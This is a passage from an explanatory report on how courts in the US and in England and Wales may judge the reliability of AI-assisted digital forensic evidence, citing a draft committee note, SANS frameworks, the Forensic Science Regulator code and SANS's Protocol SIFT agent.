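The committee's draft note is useful to examiners even without the rule. It suggests that judges consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. They would also look for validation under conditions similar to the case, and for evaluation by people independent of the developer. Naming the product, as SANS requires, would cover very little of this. The sample record would help someone audit the output, but the laboratory would still need test results.

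The draft note says judges should usually find that an AI system's reliability has not been established if nobody can explain how it reached its answer. It allows an exception if an expert can explain how the system was trained and if validation studies show a low error rate. SANS is stricter and considers any unexplained result unreliable.

### England and Wales

In England and Wales, a forensic regulator with legal powers issues a code of practice for forensic work in criminal justice under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021. The code took effect in October 2023. A court may take a failure to follow the code into account, but the failure does not automatically exclude the evidence, and following the code does not guarantee that the evidence is admitted.

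The Criminal Procedure Rules there also require an expert's report to include the information a court needs to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. The party serving the report must disclose anything it knows that might reasonably undermine the expert's reliability. If the New York case were a prosecution in London, that party might have to disclose that the tool repeatedly reported times in the wrong zone, even if the examiner had corrected the one timestamp she used.

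### What a voluntary framework can do in court

SANS describes its frameworks as practical guidance on preserving accountability and the integrity of evidence. An examiner can cite the forensic guide to show that her laboratory had a carefully planned procedure. But the judge must assess the method she used in the case, and a laboratory that follows the guide can still use an unreliable model.

The guide may also help opposing lawyers. If a laboratory has adopted it and an examiner skipped the human check on one finding, they could ask why she ignored her own laboratory's rule. Adopting a procedure that staff have no time to follow may look worse in court than having a less demanding one.

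In their DFRWS session, Casey and colleagues also asked how error rates and hallucinations affect conclusions that must withstand scrutiny. They argued that examiners have a "non-delegable" duty to evaluate and validate results, and that they cannot leave a lawyer or judge to work out whether AI output is reliable. They also polled the audience about its problems and fears, but the published abstract does not include the results.

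SANS applies a similar standard to its own agent, Protocol SIFT. SANS Institute states that the agent has not been validated for criminal or civil proceedings and would also need documentation review and peer scrutiny before being used in them. It adds that the agent "is not admissible in court", although only a judge can decide that. An examiner who used Protocol SIFT to find a browser record and then confirmed the record herself might still be allowed to testify about it, but she should expect the opposing lawyer to read SANS's warning to the jury.
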